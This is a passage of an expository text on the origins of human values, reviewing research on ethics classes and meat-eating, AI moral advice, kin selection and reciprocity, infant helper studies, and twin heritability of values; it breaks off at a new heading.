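Behavior is harder to study, and the clearest evidence about it comes from research on students' lunches. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with a total enrollment of 1,332 students. For one week, about half of the courses' existing small discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. The rest served as the control group and studied the ethics of giving to charity.

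The meat groups read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that factory farming causes great suffering and that people's enjoyment of the taste of meat does not justify it. They then discussed the article for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and received a link to an optional 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. About a week later, 43% of them agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

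The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which excluded most snacks and drinks. Before the discussions, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the control group. Among students with enough recorded purchases to judge, only one had clearly stopped buying meat, so most of the fall seems to have come from many students cutting down a little.

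The result surprised Eric Schwitzgebel, who had expected no detectable effect, partly because in earlier research philosophy professors had condemned meat-eating more than other professors did but reported eating meat about as often. His co-authors, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, had expected students to buy less meat.

The study still has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students entirely at random. For a cleaner test, they also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third of the students used them, and about 10% of each group chose a meal without meat or fish. Students' opinions correlated only weakly with their purchases (-0.13). Some students may have cut down on meat without changing their minds, or changed their minds but kept buying chicken.

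The control group also read an argument, similar to the one that moved Ruth. In it, Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save the life of someone in poverty. Afterwards, these students were slightly less likely than the meat groups to say that they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up. The study did not record whether anyone gave money, but it doesn't support the idea that a good argument will generally persuade people.

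### Argument with and without a film

The first study could not show what had changed the students' behavior, because all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians and many students had watched at least part of the video. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), covered 730 students in three courses. All the students read and discussed Rachels's article, but only about half of the groups watched the video, and most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians.

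The film made no detectable difference to what students thought. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw the film and from 37% to 56% among those who didn't. At the end of class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours, and 36% of those who saw the film did so, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

The purchase records are less clear. They cover 113 of the students, fewer than half as many as the researchers had hoped for, and 226 other students who had not taken the courses.

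| Group | Share of all purchases with meat, before and after | Share of purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, discussion and film | 30% to 21% | 51% to 37% |
| Reading and discussion only | 30% to 25% | 50% to 47% |
| Students not in the courses | 31% to 30% | 52% to 53% |

Without the film, the fall in all purchases was barely statistically significant, and the fall in larger purchases was not significant. Most likely, the article and discussion were enough to change opinions and had some effect on conduct, and the film may have added to the effect on conduct. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian, so students were probably not just copying their teachers.

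This result suggests that argument has more influence than Haidt's model implies, but it does not separate argument from emotion. Rachels's article describes the suffering of animals, which can upset students just as a film can. No group watched the film without the article, so the study can't show what effect the film would have had by itself. The students also influenced one another. The share who took the pledge ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another, and one teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

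How long such changes last is uncertain. In the first study, the effect showed no sign of fading over at least several weeks. The pandemic prevented the researchers from following the later students for a year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 economics students, some of whom heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

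These studies measured judgment and conduct, not final values, and the students could have changed as they did without acquiring a new final value. A student who already disliked cruelty to animals could have changed just by learning how farms treat them and comparing that with the pleasure of a burger. The reasoning would then have given an existing concern more influence over what the student ate. To detect a new final value, researchers would have to start with students who were indifferent to animals. They could then check, perhaps a year later, whether those students had begun to care about animals in matters the class never mentioned, such as leather shoes or mousetraps.

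### A semester of ethics

A single class exposes students to only a little moral reasoning. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students through a full semester of introductory moral philosophy at Princeton, with 62 other students as a control group. At the beginning and end of the semester, both groups rated how right or wrong they found 14 controversial practices, including abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, and how far they based each judgment on deliberation and how far on intuition or emotion. The researchers analyzed only 12 of the practices because the course had not covered the other two.

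The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the control group's. The students were also more likely to switch sides on an issue. Opinions on eating meat shifted a good deal, while opinions on abortion hardly moved.

The philosophy students reported coming to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition. Those who said they relied less on intuition were more likely to have changed their views. Those who said they deliberated more became more confident in their judgments but were no more likely to have changed them. Oktar and colleagues conclude that reasons and evidence can change moral views, mainly by leading people to distrust their intuitions. Views changed most among students who had relied heavily on intuition at first and ended up relying on it very little, which is the opposite of what one would expect if arguments could overcome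 only weak intuitions.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers also asked half of the philosophy students to reflect each week on how intuition can bias people. This should have tested the explanation more directly, but it had little or no detectable effect. The ratings are also accurate only if students know what their judgments are based on. If Hume was right that people mistake calm desires for reasoning, a student who reports relying less on intuition may just have calmer feelings than before. The study also measured only what students said was right or wrong, so it can't show whether the course changed how they lived or what they cared about for its own sake.

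### Which arguments persuade whom?

Ruth's brother heard the same argument and was unmoved, because he cared about neighbors for being neighbors. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested something similar in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, where 375 people read moral arguments for positions on nine issues. Some arguments appealed to care or fairness, and others to authority, loyalty or purity. Earlier surveys had found that conservatives were more likely than liberals to consider the last three morally relevant.

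Arguments from care and fairness could sway people across the political spectrum, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity could sway conservatives. The concerns people already endorsed predicted which kind of argument would sway them. Jansson and Strimling think this helps explain why public opinion has become more liberal on many moral issues, since arguments that appeal to both liberals and conservatives can persuade more people.

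The experiment measured opinions, and its results fit Hume's account well. A person's existing values seem to affect which arguments can persuade them. An argument from loyalty, for example, gives people a reason to change their minds if they already value loyalty. Over time, arguments could therefore change a whole population's opinions about particular practices while its underlying values stayed much the same. The experiment did not test whether arguments can create values, so it does not rule that out.

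### Advice from an AI

If people change their minds because they recognize good reasons, advice with good reasons should persuade them more than advice with none. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using advice from a language model, a computer program that generates text. The advice concerned everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300.

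In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice written by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the human as more reliable, but the advice affected both groups' answers equally. In the second study, 490 people first asked the AI for help with other problems. The researchers had instructed it to give some of them useless answers, such as recommending interpretive dance to a student whose teammates weren't doing their share. These people trusted the AI less, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

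The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Everyone answered a dilemma, received advice to take the selfish option, and answered again. One group's advice came with sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another group got the recommendation without reasons, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to keep the length equal. A third group got absurd reasons, including a warning that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated.

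Advice with sensible reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons. On a scale from -50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one, the average answer in those two groups combined fell from about 25 to 17. Absurd reasons backfired and moved answers about 7 points toward generosity, though the researchers had not predicted this. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check the reasons mostly for signs of nonsense, and defer to the recommendation unless something about the advice looks obviously wrong.

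Another possible explanation for the first result is that participants had already thought of the sensible reasons before the AI supplied them, since anyone can see that $300 is more than $200. Rachels's article, by contrast, probably contained facts about farms that many students did not know or had avoided thinking about. The dilemmas also concerned small favors and sums of money, and people may not mind being told what to do about those.

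Minutes after participants received the advice, the study measured their judgments about what someone in a story should do. It did not test whether they would act differently when selling their own laptop, or whether they came to value promises less. If people acquired lasting values by taking the word of an adviser, whether a machine or a priest, those values would come from training and not from their own reasoning.

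## What has natural selection contributed to human values?

Ruth cared about the old man next door before her friend argued with her. Many biologists would trace a concern like hers at least partly to natural selection, but it is not obvious how selection could have produced it. Ruth does her neighbor's shopping with time and money she could have spent on her own children. Inherited traits spread when they help their bearers reproduce, so a tendency to help others at one's own expense should die out. Biologists have found several explanations for how such a tendency could survive, but it is much less certain how many human values they explain.

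### Kin selection and reciprocity

The biologist William Hamilton worked out the best-known solution in 1964. A gene spreads if it causes more copies of itself to exist in the next generation, usually by helping its bearer have offspring. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, close relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene, so a gene that leads an animal to help its sister reproduce can spread too. Biologists call this kin selection.

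Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favors helping a relative:

*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured in expected offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a gene in one is also in the other because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

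Suppose that helping a relative leaves the helper with one fewer expected child and the relative with three more. For a sibling, whose relatedness is 0.5, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for helping in such cases will spread. For a cousin, whose relatedness is 0.125, 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1, so a gene for helping will become rarer. Selection would favor this sacrifice only if a sibling gained more than two children or a cousin gained more than eight.

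People count as relatives here only if they share more of their genes than the population does on average, because a gene that everybody already has cannot become more common. Strangers share most of their genes too, so that alone doesn't make them relatives.

The rule helps explain why a worker honeybee will die stinging a mammal that attacks the hive. Male bees develop from unfertilized eggs and have only one set of genes to pass on, so full sisters share 75% of their genes, whereas a worker would share only 50% with her own daughters. This can't be the whole explanation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* point out that queens often mate with several males, which makes many workers half-sisters, and that naked mole rats live in similar colonies without this genetic system.

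Kin selection does not directly explain Ruth's behavior, since she and her neighbor are unrelated. In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed that selection can also favor helping those who are likely to return the favor. If giving a favor sets an animal back 1 unit and receiving one gains it 3, two animals that trade favors each end up 2 units ahead. The arrangement fails if one takes favors and gives none, so it works only where animals meet repeatedly and stop helping cheats. Third parties who see or hear about a favor may also reward the giver, which gives individuals a reason to care about their reputations.

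The philosopher Philip Kitcher doubts that human ancestors dealt with each other in pairs often enough for the most familiar models of reciprocity to apply. Most of this work is open to a similar doubt, because biologists can show mathematically that a form of helping could have evolved in a particular way, but it is far harder to show that it did.

### A gene's interest and a person's motive

Biologists sometimes speak of a gene's "interest" in being copied, which is shorthand for the effects that make a gene more common and does not describe what anybody wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of altruism that this shorthand tends to blur. An animal is biologically altruistic if its behavior increases another's reproduction and reduces its own, whatever its motives. A person is psychologically altruistic if they care about someone else's welfare for that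 person's sake. A bee that stings to defend its hive is a biological altruist, but it presumably has no feelings about the queen's welfare. A man with no biological children who loves his adopted daughter is a psychological altruist even if his love does nothing to spread his genes.

Natural selection may explain why mothers are disposed to love their children, but the child's welfare is a final value for a mother who sits up with a sick child. She isn't thinking about genes, and most mothers in history had never heard of them. Hamilton's rule therefore doesn't imply that parents love their children as a means of spreading genes. Unselfish concern is consistent with a biological account, although people often treat it as evidence against one.

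An inherited motive can also extend well beyond the cases that made it useful. In *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (1979), George Edgin Pugh, a designer of computerized decision systems, gives the example of a little girl who mothers a puppy. She knows it isn't a baby, but it is cute in some of the same ways. Whether her maternal feelings helped her ancestors to reproduce depends on the combined effects of those feelings toward babies and puppies.

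Ruth's donations to the clinic in Malawi might have a similar explanation. Human ancestors rarely had friendly dealings with outsiders, so nearly everyone they could help was a relative or someone who might return the favor. Fairly indiscriminate sympathy could therefore have worked as well as selective sympathy, and been simpler to evolve. On this hypothesis, giving to distant strangers resembles the taste for fatty food, which was useful when fat was scarce and persists now that fat is plentiful.

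This is plausible, but it weakens the account as a scientific theory. If selection predicts concern for relatives, and concern for strangers counts as a side effect of the same tendency, it is hard to say what pattern of concern would contradict the account. Concern for strangers could also come from values that people developed by reflecting on what they learned from their culture, or from both this reflection and the evolved tendency.

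### Wilson and Pugh

E. O. Wilson is the best-known defender of a strong biological view. In *Sociobiology* (1975), he argued that philosophers who consult their intuitions about good and evil are consulting emotions, such as guilt and love, produced by parts of the brain that natural selection shaped. He accepted that cultures differ, but wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that genes hold culture on a leash. The leash is very long, he wrote, but the effects of values on the gene pool will limit which values people can keep.

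Wilson later suggested that moral and religious reflection depends on "genetic algorithms", meaning inherited rules for processing particular kinds of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he makes an exception for his own thinking, because he assumes that biologists reach their conclusions through evidence while moral philosophers reach theirs through instinct. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently, perhaps that experiments can correct biologists' mistakes and nothing similar corrects philosophers'. But that is a claim about how well moral reasoning works, and it doesn't follow from the theory of evolution.

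Wilson also left a gap between the genes and the act. A person deciding whether to lie seems to consider the options and choose, and it is not clear where an inherited tendency would come in. Pugh tried to fill this gap in *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a book Wilson praised, by comparing the brain with the automated systems he worked on. A system of the kind that interested him makes a decision in four steps:

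1. It uses incoming data to update a model of its surroundings.
2. It lists some promising courses of action.
3. It uses the model to predict the outcome of each.
4. It scores the outcomes with a formula, the value function, and carries out the action with the highest score.

The designer has to supply the value function, and small changes to it can greatly alter what the system does. Pugh argues that the brain works on the same principle, with natural selection in place of the designer. The human value function consists of sensations such as pain, hunger, joy, shame and pride. These reach the conscious mind already attached to experience, much as colors do, so a child who burns her hand remembers the stove as painful. When she later imagines touching it, the pain is part of what she imagines. On this account, people inherit the sensations by which they judge outcomes rather than any particular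 behavior, and they learn and reason about everything else.

Pugh calls the inborn criteria primary values and the learned ones secondary values. He compares secondary values to the points chess players assign to pieces. The aim of the game is checkmate, but nobody can calculate every exchange to the end, so players use rules such as a queen being worth more than a knight. In Pugh's view, honesty and other ethical principles are rules of this kind, and people keep them if following them tends to lead to outcomes that feel good by the inborn criteria.

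Some of those criteria are social. Pugh thinks people inherit a tendency to get angry at antisocial behavior, a tendency to admire generosity, and a desire to be admired. Each makes the others more useful. For instance, where people exclude those who anger them, anyone indifferent to others' opinions will do badly. The desire for admiration also makes small children eager to adopt the values around them, so culture has a large role in the theory. Critics, including the economist Friedrich Hayek, still complained that it left no proper place for cultural values. Pugh replied that a cultural value becomes one of a person's secondary values when the person adopts it.

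The theory is a strong biological view because it holds that people ultimately judge all learned criteria by the inborn ones. Pugh's main argument is that an automated system must not be able to change its ultimate criteria, because it would then almost certainly stop serving its designer's purposes. An engineer would scrap such a system, but natural selection can only make a trait rarer over generations, and in the meantime people may come to live for things that don't help pass on their genes, as celibate monks do.

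Learned values can also become ends in themselves, unlike the points in chess, which are only a guide to winning. A player who would rather lose the game than give up her queen has misunderstood what the points are for, but a man who would rather be unhappy than dishonest isn't obviously making a similar mistake. He may have learned honesty because it brought him praise, but he now values it for its own sake. Pugh could say that the man is avoiding shame. Yet people also make wills, and they care what happens to their children after they die, when they will feel neither joy nor shame about it. Planning for the children may please them now, but that is because they already care about them.

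### Is morality an adaptation?

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. A by-product is a trait that accompanied an adaptation without helping it spread. For example, blood is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, but the redness itself gave human ancestors no advantage. Pugh suggests that the enjoyment of music may similarly be a by-product of whatever makes people enjoy talking and learning language.

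Kitcher treats the capacity for moral judgment as an adaptation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the first of his three stages, human ancestors lived much as chimpanzees do now, in groups where weaker members gained by forming alliances, and they evolved a rough, limited readiness to respond to what their allies wanted. Selfishness often overrode this readiness, so they had to spend a great deal of time making peace. Next they evolved the ability to follow rules about how one ought to behave, supported by guilt and resentment. Individuals who could control themselves made better allies, and groups could grow larger. Finally, over thousands of years, cultures developed these simple rules into the moral systems known from history.

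If Kitcher is right, it is no accident that traditional moral codes have so much to do with loyalty, violence and sex. The account fits what is known, but much of the evidence that would confirm it is gone, because emotions such as resentment don't show up in the fossil record.

Ayala holds the rival view that the capacity is a by-product of general intelligence. *Evolution and Value* (Ayala, 2014) traces the foresight this capacity requires to toolmaking. Once human ancestors walked upright, their hands were free to make and use tools. To make a knife, a person has to think of cutting before there is anything to cut with, so selection favored individuals who could connect means with distant ends. The same ability lets someone see that pulling a trigger will kill a man, and without it, Ayala argues, nobody could judge pulling a trigger to be wrong. The philosopher Jesse Prinz also regards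 morality as a by-product, but he gives emotions a larger part. He thinks people build morality out of capacities that are not specifically moral, including ordinary emotions.

Ayala makes a good case that moral values require considerable intelligence, but it is less clear that intelligence is enough. He argues that people can judge one outcome better than another because abstract thought lets them compare things. But a creature could compare an enemy's death with his survival in great detail and still be indifferent between them. This is Hume's point again, that foreseeing an outcome moves only someone who already cares about it. Prinz's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it starts with creatures that have feelings.

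The presence of morality in all human societies doesn't show whether it is an adaptation or a by-product, because by-products can be universal too. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the example of knowing that we will die. Everyone knows this, and the knowledge may have helped produce religion, but in Gould's view it is just a by-product of a consciousness that evolved for other reasons.

### An evolved capacity and evolved content

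Settling that dispute would still leave open where the content of people's values comes from. FitzPatrick points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the two questions are independent, so four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Evolved feelings shape what people judge right | People reach their judgments free of such shaping |
|---|---|---|
| **The capacity for moral judgment is an adaptation** | Selection favored rule-following, and also favored the attachment to family that appears in so many of the rules. | Selection favored rule-following, but people work out the rules for themselves, much as they work out physics. |
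| **The capacity is a by-product** | Intelligent animals began to make moral judgments by accident, and their inherited sympathies and dislikes have influenced those judgments ever since. | Intelligence made moral judgment possible, and reflection within a culture supplies its content. |

Natural selection could therefore have shaped a value's content a lot or a little, whether the capacity for morality was an adaptation or an accident. FitzPatrick adds that the answer may differ between judgments. The feeling that one must protect one's own child need not have the same kind of history as the conviction that slavery is wrong.

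Ayala comes closest to the bottom right cell. His main evidence is how quickly values change. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's observation that many people now consider smoking immoral, while divorce has gone from a moral failing to a lifestyle choice. The human gene pool did not change noticeably in that time, so genes alone cannot explain such shifts, though they could still have influenced them. For example, people may have applied a long-standing concern about harm to smoking once they learned what it does to those nearby. Ayala accepts that values can't run directly against human biology for long, since a people who adopted such values would die out.

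### Cooperation in 60 societies

If evolved feelings shape the content of values, some of that content should turn up nearly everywhere. The survey of 60 societies by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse is the most systematic test. They looked for seven kinds of behavior: helping one's family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. They chose these because theories of cooperation predict that people will approve of them. For instance, kin selection predicts approval of helping one's family, and reciprocity predicts approval of returning favors.

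The researchers found 962 cases in which the ethnographic record showed whether people approved of one of these behaviors, and in 961 of them they did. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired a man for stealing openly from others because it showed that he wasn't afraid of them. They seem to have been putting bravery above respect for property, and both are on the list.

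Such near-unanimity is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral codes are arbitrary conventions. It is less informative about how people choose when the rules conflict, as when a judge's brother is on trial. Ayala similarly argues that the rule against killing looks universal until people have to apply it to abortion, the dying or enemy soldiers. The survey also can't distinguish inherited values from learned ones, since every society has reason to teach its children to cooperate.

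### Monkeys and unequal pay

If other species share a reaction, human culture cannot be its only cause. The best-known candidate for such a shared reaction is an objection to unfair treatment. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which brown capuchin monkeys handed a token to an experimenter in exchange for food. A monkey usually accepted a slice of cucumber when the monkey beside it got cucumber too. When the neighbor got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the first monkey often refused to hand over the token or rejected the cucumber.

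Researchers have since reported similar behavior in dogs and crows. Chimpanzees sometimes react badly even when they get the larger share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brosnan and de Waal (2014) suggest that protesting a smaller share kept animals from wasting effort on partners who took too much. Protesting a larger share would have protected useful partnerships that inequality might have broken up, and they suggest that in humans this second response developed into a full sense of fairness.

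The monkeys' reaction has two other possible explanations, neither of which requires them to mind that a neighbor got a better reward. A monkey that sees a grape handed out may expect one and be frustrated to get cucumber, whoever received the grape. Jan Engelmann and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the monkey is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it something better and didn't.

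A 2024 meta-analysis by Oded Ritov and colleagues of experiments on 18 species found no evidence that animals refuse food because another animal is getting more. It covered only tasks in which the animal accepts or refuses what it is offered, so other kinds of test might still find an aversion to unequal treatment. But the capuchin experiments are no longer good evidence that a sense of fairness is older than humanity. Even if the original interpretation were correct, a monkey that objects to getting less than another monkey is showing something like resentment. Objecting when a third monkey was cheated would be better evidence that it valued fairness.

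### Helpers and hinderers

Babies offer a more direct test of what people can care about before anyone has taught them. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character, the Climber, that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a Helper pushed the Climber up, and in others a Hinderer pushed it back down. The researchers then offered the infants both characters. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. If six-month-olds chose at random, all 12 would reach for the Helper in about one of every 4,000 such experiments.

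Medical Xpress (2007) reported two further experiments. One ruled out the possibility that the infants just liked the direction the Helper moved in. In the other, infants preferred a Helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a Hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

Based on these and similar results, *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2014) makes the bold claim that humans may be born with a moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how much later experience can change their moral development. If that is true, learning is not the only source of values.

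The first serious challenge came from Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*. They noticed that the Climber bounced up and down, as if pleased, when it reached the top of the hill. Infants enjoy bouncing, so they might have picked the Helper because it appeared in the scene with the bounce. When Scarf and colleagues made the Climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the Hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to pick the Hinderer. Hamlin replied in *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* that the Climber in those displays did not look steadily uphill, so the infants may not have realized it was trying to climb. She found that when its eyes were fixed on the top, infants preferred the Helper even without a bounce.

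*Infants' evaluation of prosocial and antisocial agents*, a meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian (2018), found that infants overall preferred characters who behaved well, and that this preference did not vary noticeably with age. The effect was larger when the characters gave and took things than when they helped and hindered. But there were also signs of publication bias. Among studies with 16 children, a common sample size in this field, the distribution of results suggested that some failed experiments had not been published. Meta-analyses now estimate that 58% to 68% of infants prefer the kinder character, well below the 26 out of 28 (93%) in the first study. Some replication attempts, including *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), found no preference.

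To settle the matter, researchers in 37 laboratories, Hamlin among them, agreed on a single procedure for the hill experiment and published their plan in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results for 567 infants between about five and ten months old. Of those who saw a Climber trying to get up the hill, 49.34% chose the Helper, almost exactly what one would expect by chance. The rest saw a lifeless object being pushed in the same way, and their choices did not differ reliably from chance either.

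This is much better evidence than the 2007 experiment, because the sample was about twenty times larger and nobody could choose which results to publish. The researchers conclude that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist. They tested only the hill scenario, so infants might still prefer characters who give over characters who take. But the hill experiment, which started this line of research, does not support an inborn preference for helpers.

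### Five-day-old newborns

A different method has since produced a positive result at a much younger age. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old in a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap facing a screen that showed two short animations side by side. The characters were plain gray balls. In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one animation and backed away from it in the other. In the second, a ball kept trying to climb a slope, and another ball pushed it either to the top or to the bottom.

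The most important part of the design is the control condition, in which other newborns saw a ball make the same movements toward a ball that never moved by itself. To adults this looked like one object pushing another, with nobody being helped or hindered. If newborns just like upward motion, or balls that end up close together, they should show the same preference here.

| What the newborns saw | Average time looking at the friendlier event | Average time looking at the other event | Newborns who looked longer at the friendlier event |
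|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching or avoiding another active ball | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| The same movements, with an inert ball | 30.6 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 8 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering another active ball | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| The same pushing, with an inert ball | 31.6 seconds | 37.5 seconds | 6 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

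The newborns preferred the friendlier event only when both balls seemed to be alive. They could hardly have learned this, since five-day-old babies have seen very little, and nothing like these scenes in the womb. Research on chicks provides some support, because experimenters can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see. Earlier work that Geraci and colleagues cite suggests that female chicks with no visual experience may avoid an aggressor more than its victim.

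These results still call for caution. Each group had only 18 babies, much like the small early studies whose results shrank when others repeated them. In the second experiment, the whole difference appeared in the first of two trials, which the researchers had not expected. They registered the third experiment in advance, and it succeeded, but it had no control condition because the lead researcher was changing universities and lost access to newborns. It therefore confirms that newborns look longer at the helping scene, but not why. A large trial in many hospitals, with the inert ball included, would be more informative than another small study in Catania.

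Geraci and colleagues also acknowledge that the preference may be social rather than moral. When one ball helps another up a slope, both move together toward the same place. A newborn that likes to watch things move together would look longer at this scene even if it didn't recognize the help. Newborns also look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, but researchers don't generally infer from this that newborns value faces.

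Looking and reaching also fall short of valuing because a value lasts and guides what a person does in different situations, whereas these experiments record a minute or two of looking or one grab at a toy. Even a reliable preference for helpers could be a preference for useful company, which a selfish adult also has when choosing a business partner. Stronger evidence would be a child who gave up something to help different people on different days. Slightly older infants come a little closer. Geraci and colleagues mention research in which three-month-olds who showed more concern when others were distressed were more helpful later, though babies of that age have already had three months of being comforted themselves.

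Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, found that children between one and two years old expect a character who has protected a victim to divide things equally later. This requires some grasp of character, but a person can expect others to be fair without valuing fairness. The children's inferences were related to how much social contact they had, which suggests that experience had already begun to matter.

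The newborn result, if it holds up, would be evidence of an early bias in attention, which is more modest than a moral core. A baby that looks longer at friendly encounters will see more of them, and may learn sooner what helping is and who does it. Natural selection would then have influenced the child's later values by directing attention, while the people around the child supplied most of what there was to learn.

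## How much do genes explain of the differences between people's values?

Natural selection may explain why nearly everyone cares about their family, but not why one sister puts her family first and another puts her career first. Genes could contribute to that difference, because people inherit different versions of many genes. Most of the evidence comes from studies of twins.

### The twin method

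Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they value tradition, genes are a likely reason.

To put a number on this, researchers start from the variance in a value, a measure of how much people differ in it, and divide it into three shares that add up to 1. The genetic share, *a*², is the heritability. The shared environment, *c*², covers whatever else makes children raised together alike. The non-shared environment, *e*², covers everything that makes them differ apart from their genes, including errors of measurement. The twins' correlations then give three equations:

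- Correlation between identical twins = *a*² + *c*²
- Correlation between fraternal twins = ½*a*² + *c*²
- Remainder: *e*² = 1 − correlation between identical twins

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves ½*a*², so heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.25. The difference is 0.20, so heritability is 0.40. The shared environment then accounts for 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and the non-shared environment for 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

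These percentages describe the differences within a group. They don't mean that 40% of one woman's kindness comes from her genes, and such a share may not be defined for a single person. The doubling also magnifies errors, so if one of the correlations is off by 0.05, the heritability estimate is off by ten percentage points.

### Children's values

Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Each child sorted 20 cartoons of things such as helping others or getting rich by how important those things were in the child's own life. Different experimenters tested the two twins in each pair.

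| Value group | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genetic share | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 0.45 | 0.28 | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Self-transcendence | 0.31 | 0.15 | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Conservation | 0.37 | 0.15 | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Openness to change | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The first row does not match the equations, which give self-enhancement a genetic share of 34% and a shared environment of 11%. Uzefovsky and colleagues dropped the shared environment from their model because the data fitted about as well without it, and most of its share then went to genes. The 0% for openness to change is also uncertain, because when the model allowed for all three influences, the margin of error for the genetic share ran from 0% to 40%.

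A slightly older German sample gave a different result for openness. Knafo and Spinath (2011), in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, studied 271 pairs aged 7 to 11. They estimated a heritability of 34% for the opposition between openness and conservation, and 49% for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that genes may begin to affect openness only when children are free to make more of their own choices. That could be right, but with samples this small the disagreement could also be chance. The German study also found a difference between the sexes. Genes seemed to explain much of why some girls gave self-transcendence unusually little weight (a heritability of 76%), but none of why some boys gave it unusually much.

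In most of the studies that *Beyond culture and the family* reviews, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but this range somewhat overstates the influence of genes because it leaves out the non-significant results. *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) may be a better guide, since it pooled virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. Its average heritability for the 35 studies of social values was 31%, as cited in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026).

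Estimates for any single value are less reliable. Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011), in *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, reported heritabilities from 36% to 63% for seven values in a mostly adult sample. The highest was for "prosocial" values, on which identical twins correlated at 0.68 and fraternal twins at only 0.06. The equations turn those correlations into a heritability of 124%, which is impossible. The gap between the correlations may be so large because some genes act only in combinations, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins seldom do. It may also be partly luck, since there were only 93 identical pairs and 50 fraternal ones. Valuing achievement had a heritability of 43% in this study, but an earlier study led by the same researcher found no genetic effect on it.

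### Why children resemble their parents

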